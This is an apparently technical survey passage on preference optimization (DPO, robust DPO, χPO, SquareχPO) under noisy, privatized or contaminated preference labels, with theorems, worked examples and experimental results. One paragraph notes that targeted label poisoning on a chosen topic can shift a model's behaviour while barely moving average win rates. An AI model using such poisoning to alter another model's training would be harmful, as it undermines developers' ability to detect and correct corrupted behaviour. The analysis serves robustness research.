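*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) simulates labeling errors on obvious pairs. The true reward differences are linear in known features, and the simulation flips labels only on pairs with a difference of at least 3.5, at rates of 5% and 10%. The angle between the preference vector that DPO learns and the true one averages 0.150, nearly double the 0.078 it averages with correct labels.

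### Spillover to other pairs

With only one label per pair, an unrestricted policy could fit every label almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, and would learn nothing about other pairs. A language model generalizes because it uses the same parameters for every pair, so wrong labels also affect what it learns about other pairs.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive the mechanism for a simplified model in which each response is a single token and only the last layer trains. Under DPO, the margin of example j grows at a rate proportional to

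(β²/n)·Σᵢ σ(−mᵢ)·cᵢⱼ·⟨g(xᵢ), g(xⱼ)⟩.

The vector g(x) contains the features the network computes from the prompt. The factor cᵢⱼ is positive if the labels of examples i and j favour the same token over the same alternative, and negative if they rank the two tokens in opposite order. A wrong label on example i therefore moves a correctly labelled example j in the wrong direction when their prompts have similar features. The size of this effect is the pull of the wrong label multiplied by the similarity of the two prompts.

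Suppose a policy class can express only one overall preference between detailed and short responses, the same for cooking as for chemistry, and the data is split evenly between the two topics. Honest annotators pick the detailed response 55% of the time on both. A fifth of the chemistry labels come from a source that always picks the short response, which lowers the recorded rate for detailed responses on chemistry to 44%. The average over both topics is 49.5%, so DPO learns a factor of 0.82 at β = 0.1 and slightly disfavours detailed responses on cooking too, although every cooking label is honest. The square loss would give the same result, since it also fits the average.

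A bounded loss helps when the wrong labels fall on pairs with large reward differences. Suppose the difference between two rewards is θ·v, where v is how many more errors the worse response contains, and the true θ is 0.2. In half of the pairs v is 1, so honest annotators pick the better response 55% of the time. In the other half v is 50, and they practically always pick it. Now suppose 1% of the labels on these obvious pairs are wrong. With unlimited data, the log loss lowers θ from 0.2 to 0.093, because a larger θ would greatly increase the loss on those few wrong labels. On the close pairs, whose labels are all honest, the policy's preference for the better response falls from 7.4-fold to 2.5-fold. With the squared loss on probabilities, θ stays within 0.001 of 0.2.

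How far label errors spread also depends on whether they follow a pattern. In another set of simulations, Luo and colleagues flip between 10% and 40% of the labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, the angle between the learned and the true preference vector averages about 0.15 in both designs. Random flips raise it to 0.38 and patterned flips to 0.59. Random errors partly cancel, but with patterned errors the model learns a preference for the irrelevant feature and applies it to every pair.

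### Generalization bounds under random flips

Im and Li also bound how often a model trained on flipped labels misorders new pairs. The result covers DPO and related losses, including IPO and SLiC. Their data consist of two equally large clusters of prompts, each with a different token as the better response. Within each cluster, the feature vectors have length 1 and scatter around a mean direction, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a normal distribution on a sphere. The geometry depends on the dimension d, a concentration γ that is larger for tighter clusters, and the angle 2φ between the two mean directions. Each of the n labels flips independently with probability η.

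The analysis follows training for a limited time, short enough that the boundary between the two predictions turns by at most a small angle δ from its initial direction. This suits fine-tuning better than an analysis of the final minimum would, since developers usually stop early. The theorem requires n ≥ 25, d ≥ 64, tan φ ≤ √(log n), and a positive value for

A = γ/(5(γ+2)) − cos φ − 2√δ.

If the flip rate satisfies

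η ≤ 1/2 − (16/A² + 3/2)·((2+γ)/γ)·√(log n / n),

then with probability at least 1 − 4/n − 8/(n²d²), the share of new pairs that the model misorders is at most

c·exp(−dγ²/(5(2+γ))), for some constant c.

The flip rate η does not appear in this last expression, so the error bound is the same at every flip rate below the threshold. For d = 4,096 and γ = 1, the bound is of order e^(−273). Noise only affects how much data is needed to keep η below the threshold. That amount grows like 1/(1−2η)², up to a logarithmic factor. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% multiplies it by 4, and raising the rate from 10% to 45% multiplies it by 64.

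When the flip rate η is 1/2, the labels carry no information and the expected error is exactly one half. Im and Li show that the second derivative of the expected error with respect to η is zero there, so the error approaches one half along a nearly straight line. This is because reversing all the labels changes the flip rate from η to 1−η and exchanges right and wrong predictions, so the expected error at 1−η is one minus the expected error at η.

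The theorem's formal conditions are very strict. The first term of A is always below 1/5, so cos φ must be too, which puts the two mean directions at least 157° apart. It also makes tan φ larger than √24, so the condition tan φ ≤ √(log n) requires n to exceed e²⁴, about 26 billion comparisons, far more than any preference dataset contains. The theorem is useful for the pattern it predicts, a flat stretch followed by a nearly straight decline, but not as a guarantee for any particular dataset.

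The theorem also has limited relevance to Huber contamination. It assumes random flips, and it measures misordered pairs rather than the suboptimality gap, so it contains no coverage term. Im and Li expect a higher error for a worst-case choice of corrupted examples but do not prove a bound. They also suggest using the average flip rate as η when rates vary between examples. That seems safe only when the clusters' mean directions are nearly opposite, as the theorem requires, because the model then also learns about each cluster from the other's labels. If the mean directions were at right angles, flipping 60% of the labels in one cluster and none in the other would give an average of 30%, but the model would still learn the wrong answer for the corrupted cluster.

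The predicted pattern appears in experiments. Im and Li fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic datasets that test for particular behaviours, and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. They chose these datasets because the labels are fairly clean, whereas earlier work estimates the noise in Anthropic's better-known HH-RLHF dataset at 25% or more. Test accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average features of the two kinds of prompts are 18.3 apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they are 5.1 apart.

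The separation depends on the model as well as the data. On the safety behaviour, it was 3.3 for a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which was the least robust to flipped labels, and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of the larger model, which was the most robust.

### How much quality an ordinary DPO model loses

Accuracy on labelled pairs is only an indirect measure of the quality of a model's own responses. In *PLC-DPO*, Luo and colleagues measured the responses directly, using a benchmark from Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026). They took Qwen2.5-1.5B after supervised fine-tuning and trained it with DPO at β = 0.01 on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset built on AI judgements of responses. They flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random and ran each setting with three random seeds. They then used a separate reward model to compare each model's responses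 to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained without added flips.

*TUR-DPO* (2026) contains a similar test on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Labels flipped | Win rate against DPO without added flips, UltraFeedback (Luo and colleagues) | DPO win rate on GSM8K (*TUR-DPO*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 56.2% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 47.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 42.1% |

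Both win rates fall by about 16 points when 30% of labels are flipped, but by only a few points when 10% are. The two columns use different tasks and comparisons, so their levels can't be compared. On GSM8K, the flips also raised the model's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.10 to 0.16.

On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels removes roughly half of what DPO had gained over the fine-tuned starting model. This estimate relies on a result from Cho and colleagues, who report that the starting model, without any preference training, wins 21.6% of comparisons with a DPO model on the same kind of prompts. The estimate is approximate because their DPO model trained for one epoch (one pass over the data), while the models in the table trained for two.

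The 0% row has no added flips, but UltraFeedback already contains errors and near-ties. The decline in win rate has two causes. Random flips shrink the reward differences that DPO learns, and they make the learned direction less accurate. A lower β could partly offset the shrinkage but not the loss of accuracy. Luo and colleagues kept β fixed, so their win rates don't show how much each cause contributes.

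Earlier experiments used smaller models and simpler tasks. In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They used 10,000 comparisons and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. The standard deviation was 0.32, about what would result if seven in eight reviews scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so the noise probably lowered the reward sharply for a minority of reviews and barely affected the others. The effect also varied during training, with an average reward of 0.72 after 400 steps.

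All of these language-model experiments flip labels at random, so they measure how much DPO loses to careless labelling but not how much it would lose to a bad source with a consistent bias. They also don't cover targeted poisoning, where an attacker corrupts labels on a chosen topic to change the model's behaviour there. Such an attack needs far fewer wrong labels and can easily go unnoticed in an average win rate. If the topic makes up 1% of the test prompts and the model loses every comparison on it, a win rate of 50% falls to 49.5%. That drop is smaller than the standard deviation between random seeds in the UltraFeedback experiment, which was about one point.

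## Correcting the loss when the flip rate is known

Random flipping at a known rate η is the easiest corruption to correct, because it changes every preference probability by the same formula. A true probability p becomes the recorded probability

q = η + (1−2η)p,

and solving for p gives p = (q−η)/(1−2η). Preference datasets rarely repeat a pair, so nobody can measure q pair by pair and apply this formula directly. The correction has to happen during training. One method changes the loss on each label, and another changes the probability that the model predicts for it. Under either method, the flips multiply the main error term by c = 1/(1−2η).

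### The de-biased loss

Let ℓ(y) be the DPO loss on a label y, and ℓ(ȳ) the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues look for a corrected loss ℓ̃ whose average over the random flip equals the loss on the honest label. If the honest label is y, the dataset contains y with probability 1−η and ȳ with probability η, so the corrected loss must satisfy

(1−η)·ℓ̃(y) + η·ℓ̃(ȳ) = ℓ(y),

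and the same equation with y and ȳ exchanged. The solution is

ℓ̃(y) = [(1−η)·ℓ(y) − η·ℓ(ȳ)] / (1−2η).

Substituting this into the first equation cancels the ℓ(ȳ) terms and leaves ℓ(y) with the coefficient ((1−η)² − η²)/(1−2η), which equals 1. Robust DPO (rDPO) minimizes this corrected loss over the recorded labels, without identifying which ones flipped.

For a pair with p = 0.9 and η = 0.2, about 74 of 100 recorded labels favour the better response and 26 the worse one, so standard DPO learns a probability of 0.74. In the de-biased loss, each label counts as 4/3 of a vote for the response it favours and minus 1/3 of a vote for the other. The better response gets 74·4/3 − 26/3 = 90 votes and the worse one gets 26·4/3 − 74/3 = 10, so the loss is smallest at a probability of 0.9.

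Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds the two losses with weights 1−η and η instead of subtracting one from the other. This is label smoothing, and it moves the learned probability toward 1/2 a second time, after the label flips have already done so. On the same pair, the learned probability is 0.8·0.74 + 0.2·0.26, or about 0.64.

For the log loss, the de-biased formula simplifies. If m is the margin of the recorded winner over the recorded loser, then ℓ(ȳ) = ℓ(y) + m, and so

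ℓ̃(y) = −log σ(m) − (η/(1−2η))·m.

Robust DPO is therefore standard DPO with a constant extra push towards larger margins. Each label's weight in the gradient rises from σ(−m) to σ(−m) + η/(1−2η), whether the label is right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped label therefore moves the policy in the wrong direction more strongly than it does under DPO. The correction works because fewer than half of the labels flip, so the extra push is on average towards the honest answer, by exactly enough to offset the flips. It does not limit the influence of any single label, as a method called "robust" in statistics usually would.

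The cancellation can fail in small samples. If at least nine out of ten labels on the pair above favour the better response, which happens about 22% of the time, the corrected count for the worse response is negative. The loss then keeps falling as the predicted probability approaches 1 and has no minimum. With one label per pair, a policy that fit each pair separately would always have this problem. Preventing it requires shared parameters, a limit on their size, or early stopping. The flips also add noise to the loss, with a standard deviation of √(η(1−η))·|m|/(1−2η) per label, which is 0.67·|m| at η = 0.2 and 2.4·|m| at η = 0.4.

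### The theorem for robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the suboptimality gap for log-linear policies, where π_θ(a|x) is proportional to exp⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩ for d fixed features φ. The theorem assumes that the class contains the optimal policy of the KL-penalized objective, that parameters, features and rewards have limited size, and that responses from π_ref vary in every direction of the feature space. Leaving out constants and the size limits, the gap to that optimal policy is with high probability at most of order

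(√κ / (γβ(1−2η)))·√(d/n) + √κ·(d/n)^(1/4).

Here γ is a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid over the margins the class can produce, so 1/γ grows exponentially with the range of the implicit rewards. The coverage term κ compares how much the features vary under a policy with how much they vary under π_ref, in the direction where the ratio is largest.

The proof bounds the gap using the KL divergence between the optimal and the learned policy. For log-linear policies, this divergence is half the squared error in θ, measured with the feature covariance of some policy between the two. Which policy that is depends on the data, so κ has to be a maximum over every policy in the class.

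Zhou and colleagues later objected that the result gives a rate of only n^(−1/4) in the linear case, where n^(−1/2) is possible, that it needs coverage of all policies, and that for general classes the gap doesn't vanish as n grows. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data at the n^(−1/4) rate and 4 times as much at the n^(−1/2) rate.

The original theorem supports most of this. The slow term arises because the proof replaces the feature covariance in the sample with the true one. To make this step valid at any sample size, the proof adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix, with λ of order √(d/n), and this introduces a term proportional to √λ. Chowdhury and colleagues also state that the slow term disappears if the sample covariance is invertible. Their proof still needs λ in that case, but their coverage assumption guarantees that the sample covariance is close to the true one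 once n is large enough. The faster rate therefore holds for large n, so the criticism of the rate is fair only for smaller samples, while the complaint about coverage is correct at every sample size.

The complaint about general classes is also correct, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. For neural networks, their bound on the error in θ contains a term that depends on how strongly the network's outputs curve as the weights change. This term is zero for log-linear policies, but otherwise it does not shrink as n grows. It seems to come from the proof, which bounds the error in the weights even though only the predictions matter, and not from the loss. The de-biased loss equals the clean loss in expectation, so for any finite class with bounded margins, the counting argument behind log|Π| shows that the learned preference probabilities approach the true ones on pairs from π_ref.

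### Putting the flip rate into the likelihood

The other correction keeps ordinary maximum likelihood. If the policy implicitly gives the answer 1 a probability s, a recorded 1 should appear with probability

s̃ = η + (1−2η)s.

The loss is minus the logarithm of this adjusted probability for the recorded label. With enough data, the loss is smallest when s̃ = q, which means s = p. In the example, solving 0.2 + 0.6·s = 0.74 gives s = 0.9 again.

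Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss but objected that its average differs from the clean DPO loss. This difference is harmless because the minimum is in the right place. An earlier result also counted against the loss. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023), Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan studied maximum likelihood for reward models with deliberately flipped labels, obtained a rate that was too slow, and designed the de-biased loss as a replacement. Weng and colleagues show that the slow rate came from the earlier analysis rather than from maximum likelihood itself.

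The two corrections treat individual labels differently. Suppose η = 0.2 and the policy has already learned the correct reward difference, 3, for a group of pairs. Honest annotators then pick the better response 95% of the time, and 77% of the recorded labels favour it. The table gives each label's weight in the gradient and the average pull on the margin. A negative pull means that training shrinks a margin that is already correct.

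| Loss | Weight of a label for the better response | Weight of a label for the worse response | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.18 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.15 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| De-biased loss | 0.38 | 1.29 | 0 |
| Likelihood correction | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0 |

Both corrections have zero average gradient at the true value, but the gradients from individual labels are about eleven times as large under the de-biased loss, which makes training noisier. Under the likelihood correction, a label that contradicts a confident policy has little effect, because a random flip explains it well. The loss on any label is at most −log η, or 1.61 at η = 0.2. The disadvantage is that this loss is not convex in the margin, so gradient descent can stall at a poor solution even with log-linear policies, for which the de-biased loss is convex.

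### A guarantee for general classes

Weng and colleagues prove that the likelihood correction works for any finite class that contains the truth, and use covering numbers to extend the result to infinite classes. Their central lemma, which they derive from a standard theorem about maximum likelihood, bounds the error in the preference probabilities. The whole argument is short when the labels are independent.

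Take one policy in the class and compare its adjusted predictions with the true distribution of the recorded labels. Let H² be the squared Hellinger distance between them, which is the sum over both answers of (√P − √P*)², averaged over pairs. For a single label, consider the square root of the policy's likelihood divided by the true likelihood. Its mean is exactly 1 − H²/2. For n independent labels, the mean of the product is therefore at most e^(−nH²/2), and by Markov's inequality this also limits the probability that the policy fits the sample at least as well as the truth does. Adding up over the class, as in the derivation of log|Π| for clean data, shows that with probability 1−δ the best-fitting policy has

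H² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

This argument does not require the log loss to be bounded, but the adjusted model must be able to express the true distribution of the recorded labels.

Undoing the adjustment takes one more step. The squared difference between two probabilities of answering 1 is at most H², and adjusting for flips shrinks every such difference by the factor 1−2η. The root-mean-square error in the honest preference probabilities is therefore at most

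c·√(2·log(|Π|/δ)/n).

With a million policies, 100,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this is 0.018 for clean labels, 0.031 at η = 0.2 and 0.092 at η = 0.4.

To get from probabilities to a policy, Weng and colleagues combine the corrected likelihood with the heavier penalty of χPO, and call the algorithm PrivχPO. For any comparison policy π*, a suitable β gives, up to a constant,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ e^(2R_max)·(V_max/R_max)·√(C^π*)·c·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

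V_max bounds the differences in implicit reward that the class can express, and the exponential factor comes from converting probabilities back into rewards. The realizability assumption now refers to the optimal policy under χPO's penalty. Compared with the theorem for robust DPO, this one covers general classes, always has the n^(−1/2) rate, and needs coverage only of π*. However, the right β depends on C^π*, so choosing β requires deciding roughly how far π* can be from π_ref.

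### Private labels as flipped labels

Labels are sometimes flipped deliberately to protect annotators' privacy, since a preference can reveal things such as a political opinion or an attitude to financial risk. Under randomized response, a survey technique that Warner introduced in 1965, a program reverses each label with a fixed probability before the developer sees it, so every annotator can plausibly deny the recorded label.

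The strength of the protection is a number ε. Local differential privacy at level ε requires that changing the true answer multiplies the probability of any recorded answer by at most e^ε. For randomized response, the largest such ratio is (1−η)/η. Setting it equal to e^ε gives

η = 1/(1+e^ε) and c(ε) = (e^ε+1)/(e^ε−1).

Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy. The last column of the table shows how many private labels give the same error bound as one clean label.

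| ε | Flip rate η | Factor c | Labels needed per clean label (c²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 20.0 | 401 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 4.08 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 2.16 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1.31 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 1.1 |

At ε = 0.5, nearly 38% of the labels are wrong, and a developer needs about 17 times as much data. A better privacy mechanism can't remove the need for more data. Weng and colleagues point out that the lower bounds with the factor c(ε) hold for every mechanism that protects labels to the same degree, not only for randomized response.

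Learning from private labels is statistically the same problem as learning from randomly flipped labels, so a theorem about one applies to the other. The assumptions fit privacy better than human error, because the developer sets η and a random number generator makes the flips independent. If some labels are also corrupted, it matters whether the corruption happens before or after the deliberate flips.

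### When the flip rate is wrong

Suppose the true rate is η but the learner uses η′. With unlimited data, both corrections then aim for

s = 1/2 + (p − 1/2)·(1−2η)/(1−2η′).

The learned preference on each pair still has the correct direction, but it is too weak if the assumed flip rate η′ is below the true rate η and too strong if η′ is above it. The error is |2p−1|·|η′−η|/(1−2η′), which more data can't reduce. The same gap between η′ and η causes a larger error at high flip rates. For p = 0.7, assuming a rate of 0.10 when the true rate is 0.05 gives an estimate of 0.725, but assuming 0.40 when the true rate is 0.35 gives 0.8.

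Overestimating the flip rate is especially risky on clear-cut pairs. If p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the recorded probability is 0.82, and a learner who assumes η′ = 0.2 computes an impossible probability of 1.03. The likelihood correction then pushes s to 1, and the de-biased loss again has no minimum. Underestimating is safer, since both methods reduce to standard DPO at η′ = 0.

The data can rule out some overestimates, because under random flipping no recorded probability can be below η or above 1−η. If 97% of the labels agree on some large group of pairs, the flip rate can't exceed 3%. Chowdhury and colleagues instead tune η by cross-validation. On Anthropic's dialogue data they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. But accuracy depends only on which response the policy ranks higher, and for a single pair every η′ below one half gives the same ranking.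 Cross-validation can find a setting that trains well, but its result is weak evidence about the actual flip rate.

### When the errors are not random flips

If errors are more common in one direction, a symmetric correction can increase the bias they cause. In the earlier example, a tenth of the labels come from people who always pick the longer response. This makes q 0.55 for two equally good responses, which standard DPO turns into a 7.4-fold preference for the longer one. These people contradict an honest annotator half the time, so a developer might estimate η = 0.05. The correction moves q further from one half whether the gap reflects quality or bias, so here it raises q to 0.556 and the preference to 9.3-fold.

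Both methods need a known formula relating q to p, but the flips don't have to be symmetric. If honest answers of 1 flip at a known rate η₁ and honest answers of 0 flip at a known rate η₀, then q = η₀ + (1−η₀−η₁)p, which both methods can invert just as well as the symmetric formula.

Under Huber contamination the flip rate is no longer known, because the bad source's probability b of answering 1 is unknown and can differ from pair to pair. Setting η = α is right only if the bad source's answer distribution is the opposite of the honest one. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.55, a source that always votes for the worse response lowers q to 0.495, and the correction moves it further in the wrong direction, to 0.494. The correction also widens the interval that the bad source controls from α to c·α, or from 0.1 to 0.125 in this example. The correction can fail even when the bad source always agrees with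 the majority. Such a source raises p = 0.9 to q = 0.91, which is above the limit of 0.9 that flips at η = 0.1 would allow, and the de-biased loss then has no minimum.

The proofs of both guarantees therefore no longer apply. The average of the de-biased loss no longer equals the clean loss, and the likelihood argument requires the adjusted model to contain the true distribution of the recorded labels, which it no longer does. Weng and colleagues leave open whether the log loss has any guarantee under Huber contamination, and name the fact that it is unbounded as the main obstacle. That obstacle may be less serious than it sounds, since PrivχPO clips predicted reward differences at ±2R_max, which keeps the loss on any label below about 2R_max + 1. But this bound grows with the reward range, so wrong labels on clear-cut pairs can still add far more loss than right ones.

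## Replacing the log loss with a bounded one

Zhou and colleagues present SquareχPO as the first alignment method with a meaningful guarantee under Huber contamination for general classes. It penalizes distance from π_ref more heavily than DPO does, which protects the learner where data are sparse. It also replaces DPO's log loss with a loss that never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of a bad label. Huang and colleagues had already introduced the heavier penalty in χPO, which keeps the log loss.

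### A heavier penalty for leaving the reference policy

Write u = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) for the factor by which a policy raises or lowers the probability of a response. χPO starts from an objective that adds a second penalty, the χ² divergence, to the KL divergence:

E_π[r(x,a)] − β·D_χ²(π‖π_ref) − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where D_χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½·E_ref[(u−1)²].

Expanding the square gives D_χ² = (C^π − 1)/2. The new penalty is therefore, up to a constant, the concentrability coefficient, which measures how poorly the data cover π.

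At the optimum, shifting a little probability between two responses must change the reward and the penalty by equal amounts. The marginal penalty of a response is β times the derivative of ½(u−1)² + u·log u, which is u + log u. This gives

r(x,a) = β·φ(u) + Z(x), with φ(u) = u + log u,

where Z(x) is again a constant for each prompt that cancels in comparisons. DPO has log u in place of φ(u), so the switch from DPO to χPO takes about one line of code.

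The KL term is still necessary. With the χ² penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and the formula for r fails for those responses. The logarithm goes to minus infinity at u = 0, which keeps every probability positive. Huang and colleagues show that the KL term can have any positive weight up to 1 without changing the guarantee.

The two penalties lead to very different policies when a rare response has a high estimated reward. Suppose β = 0.1 and the estimated reward of one rare response is 1 higher than that of everything else. The KL penalty alone lets its probability grow by a factor of up to e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the mixed penalty by a factor of about 9. If π_ref gives this response probability 0.001, its probability rises to 96% under the KL penalty alone and to 0.9% under the mixed penalty. The mixed penalty limits only increases this strongly, and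 a response whose estimated reward is 1 lower than that of everything else becomes thousands of times less probable under either penalty.

### Why the guarantee needs coverage of one policy only

Suppose the learner's implicit reward estimates reward differences between responses from π_ref with root-mean-square error ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the average error under another policy π can be as large as about √(C^π)·ε, so the learner may overrate π by that much. The table compares this possible overrating with the two penalties for policies that always give one particular response.

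| Probability of the response under π_ref | Possible overrating | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2·ε | 2.3·β | 4.5·β |
| 0.001 | 32·ε | 6.9·β | 500·β |
| 0.000001 | 1,000·ε | 13.8·β | 500,000·β |

The KL penalty grows far more slowly than the possible overrating, so a learner with only this penalty can end up choosing a policy because of an error in its reward. The χ² penalty grows faster than the overrating. For any C, β and ε,

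√C·ε ≤ β·C/2 + ε²/(2β),

because the right side minus the left is a square divided by 2. Call the estimated reward of a policy minus its penalties its score, and measure all rewards from the average under π_ref. The score of any policy then exceeds its true reward by at most β/2 + ε²/(2β), however badly the data cover that policy.

The learned policy π̂ has the highest score, so it scores at least as high as the comparison policy π*. The score of π* falls below its true reward by at most its own penalties plus √(C^π*)·ε. The resulting bound on the gap J(π*) − J(π̂) depends on C^π* but not on the coefficient of π̂. The argument is the same whether ε comes from a small sample or from bad labels.

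χPO never computes these scores, since it fits the policy directly to the labels. But every policy is the best one for its own implicit reward under the mixed penalty, as it is in DPO under the KL penalty. Fitting the labels therefore produces a policy that already maximizes the score, and Huang and colleagues call this the central technical step of their proof.

The effect is large in their example with four responses when the learner picks the wrong one of the two rare responses. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, χPO gives the wrong response 0.24% of the time and the safe response a₀ nearly always, so its average reward is about 0.001 lower than that of a₀. DPO with the same β gives the wrong response practically always, and its average reward is 0.5 lower. DPO also lowers the probability of every response that appears in the data, including the preferred ones, as several groups have reported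 from real DPO training.

Another proposed remedy adds a fine-tuning term to the DPO loss that rewards high probability for responses from π_ref. The guarantees for this method require the policy class to be convex (roughly, to contain every mixture of its policies), which is unrealistic for language models. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity the method can fail in the same way as DPO.

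They also tested χPO on a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summaries beat those of a baseline. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
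| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods' best results differ by no more than the noise. χPO does better when training runs too long or β is too small, which helps a developer who can't easily tell in advance which settings are safe. The experiment added no label errors, so it supports only the first of SquareχPO's two changes.

### The SquareχPO objective

SquareχPO keeps φ and replaces the log loss. Let u¹ and u⁰ be the probability ratios of the two responses a¹ and a⁰. The predicted probability that a¹ wins is

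p(π) = σ( clip[ β·φ(u¹) − β·φ(u⁰) ] ),

where the clip replaces any value outside the interval from −2R_max to 2R_max with the nearest end of the interval. The algorithm returns the policy in Π that minimizes

Σᵢ ( pᵢ(π) − yᵢ )².

This is the square loss over probability, which Brier introduced in 1950 to score weather forecasts. Zhou and colleagues write it with labels of ±1, which multiplies the loss by 4, and with an extra factor for private labels. Weng and colleagues point out that the algorithm doesn't need the contamination rate α as an input, and α doesn't appear in the objective. The developer does have to supply β and R_max.

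Suppose β = 0.1 and R_max = 1, and for one training pair the policy has doubled the probability of a¹ and halved that of a⁰. Then φ(2) = 2.69 and φ(0.5) = −0.19, so the implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × (2.69 + 0.19), or about 0.29. This is inside the clipping interval, and the predicted probability is 0.57, compared with 0.53 under DPO. The loss is (1 − 0.57)², or about 0.18, if the label is 1, and 0.57², or about 0.33, if it is 0.

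A gradient step on the label 1 then raises the probability of a¹ relative to that of a⁰. Increasing a response's log-probability by a small amount t raises its implicit reward by β(1+u)·t, compared with β·t in DPO. When a response is already well above its reference probability, a smaller increase in probability therefore gives the same gain in reward.

Clipping improves the bound, and it does not change the correct answer because true reward differences never exceed R_max in size. The proof converts errors in probability into errors in reward, and the conversion factor can reach e^R + 2 + e^(−R) for reward differences of size up to R. With R_max = 2, clipping limits R to 4 and the factor to about 57. Without clipping, a class that can express differences of 10 would have a factor of about 22,000.

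The clipping interval extends to 2R_max, although the true difference always lies within R_max. Any prediction that gets clipped therefore misses the true difference by more than R_max, and an accurate fit can do this on only a few pairs.

During training, a pair outside the clipping interval has no gradient. With β = 0.1 and R_max = 1, this happens once the policy has made a¹ about 18 times as probable as before, if the probability of a⁰ stays the same. Further labels preferring a¹ then have no effect, which is harmless, but labels preferring a⁰ have no effect either, so if the policy has overshot, only other pairs can correct this.

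### How the two losses treat a wrong label

Let m again be the margin and s = σ(m) the probability that the policy gives to the recorded label. As the margin grows, the log loss, −log s, falls at the rate 1−s, and the square loss, (1−s)², falls at the rate 2s(1−s)². In the table, "pull of the label" means this rate.

| Margin | Log loss | Pull under log loss | Square loss | Pull under square loss |
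|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.035 |
| −8 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0007 |

At a margin of −4, the policy gives the recorded label only a 2% probability of being correct. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin is then about twice its value at a margin of zero under the log loss, but only about a seventh of that value under the square loss. The square loss gradient peaks at 0.30, when the policy gives the recorded label a probability of one third, and shrinks as that probability falls further.

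The square loss also reduces the influence of correct labels on clear-cut pairs. A label's pull under the square loss equals its pull under the log loss multiplied by 2s(1−s), which is the same for both possible labels on a pair. This factor is 0.5 on an undecided pair and 0.035 at a margin of 4 or −4. Because it scales correct and wrong labels equally, the balance between them and the resulting bias stay the same on any one pair. But the square loss gives less weight to pairs about which the policy is confident, which limits how much wrong labels on those pairs affect other pairs.

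### What the bounded loss costs

The policy can also be confident and wrong. A correct label that contradicts it at a margin of −4 has the same small pull of 0.035. If each training step moves the margin in proportion to the pull, bringing it from −4 back to 0 takes about 7 times as many steps as under the log loss, and from −8 about 170 times as many. Training starts with every margin at 0, where the pull is strong, so the danger is that a policy first learns a wrong generalization from some pairs and then can't unlearn it on others.

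The log loss is convex in the margin. The square loss is convex only for margins above −0.69, and below that it flattens out towards 1. With several pairs, gradient descent on the square loss can therefore fail to reach the global minimum. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and the data contain two labels, with margins θ and −10θ. The total square loss has its minimum, 0.32, near θ = −0.2, but gradient descent from θ = 0.5 increases θ without bound, and the total loss approaches 1. The log loss has only one minimum here, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. Gradient descent on the square loss also reaches the correct minimum from θ = 0, so starting at the reference policy helps, although it is no guarantee in larger models.

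No common loss is convex in the weights of a neural network. The DPO loss is convex for log-linear policies, but the χPO loss generally isn't, even for these policies, because φ(u) isn't linear in the parameters. The square loss adds flat regions to a problem that is already hard to solve exactly.

Zhou and colleagues tested SquareχPO on GPT2-large with 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial decisions. They planted wrong labels with 10% probability, then randomly flipped labels with 38% probability as a privacy mechanism, which left about 40% of the labels wrong. A Llama model judged the responses against those of the fine-tuned starting model. The win rate was 67.0% for SquareχPO and 64.2% for χPO. When the planted errors came after the random flips, about 44% of the labels were wrong, and the win rates were 60.0% and 59.8%. This is weak evidence for the square loss. The test set had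 only about 170 prompts, which alone gives a standard error of nearly 4 points in a single run. SquareχPO also corrects for the random flips, which plain χPO doesn't, so even a clear difference could have come from that correction.

### The difference from IPO

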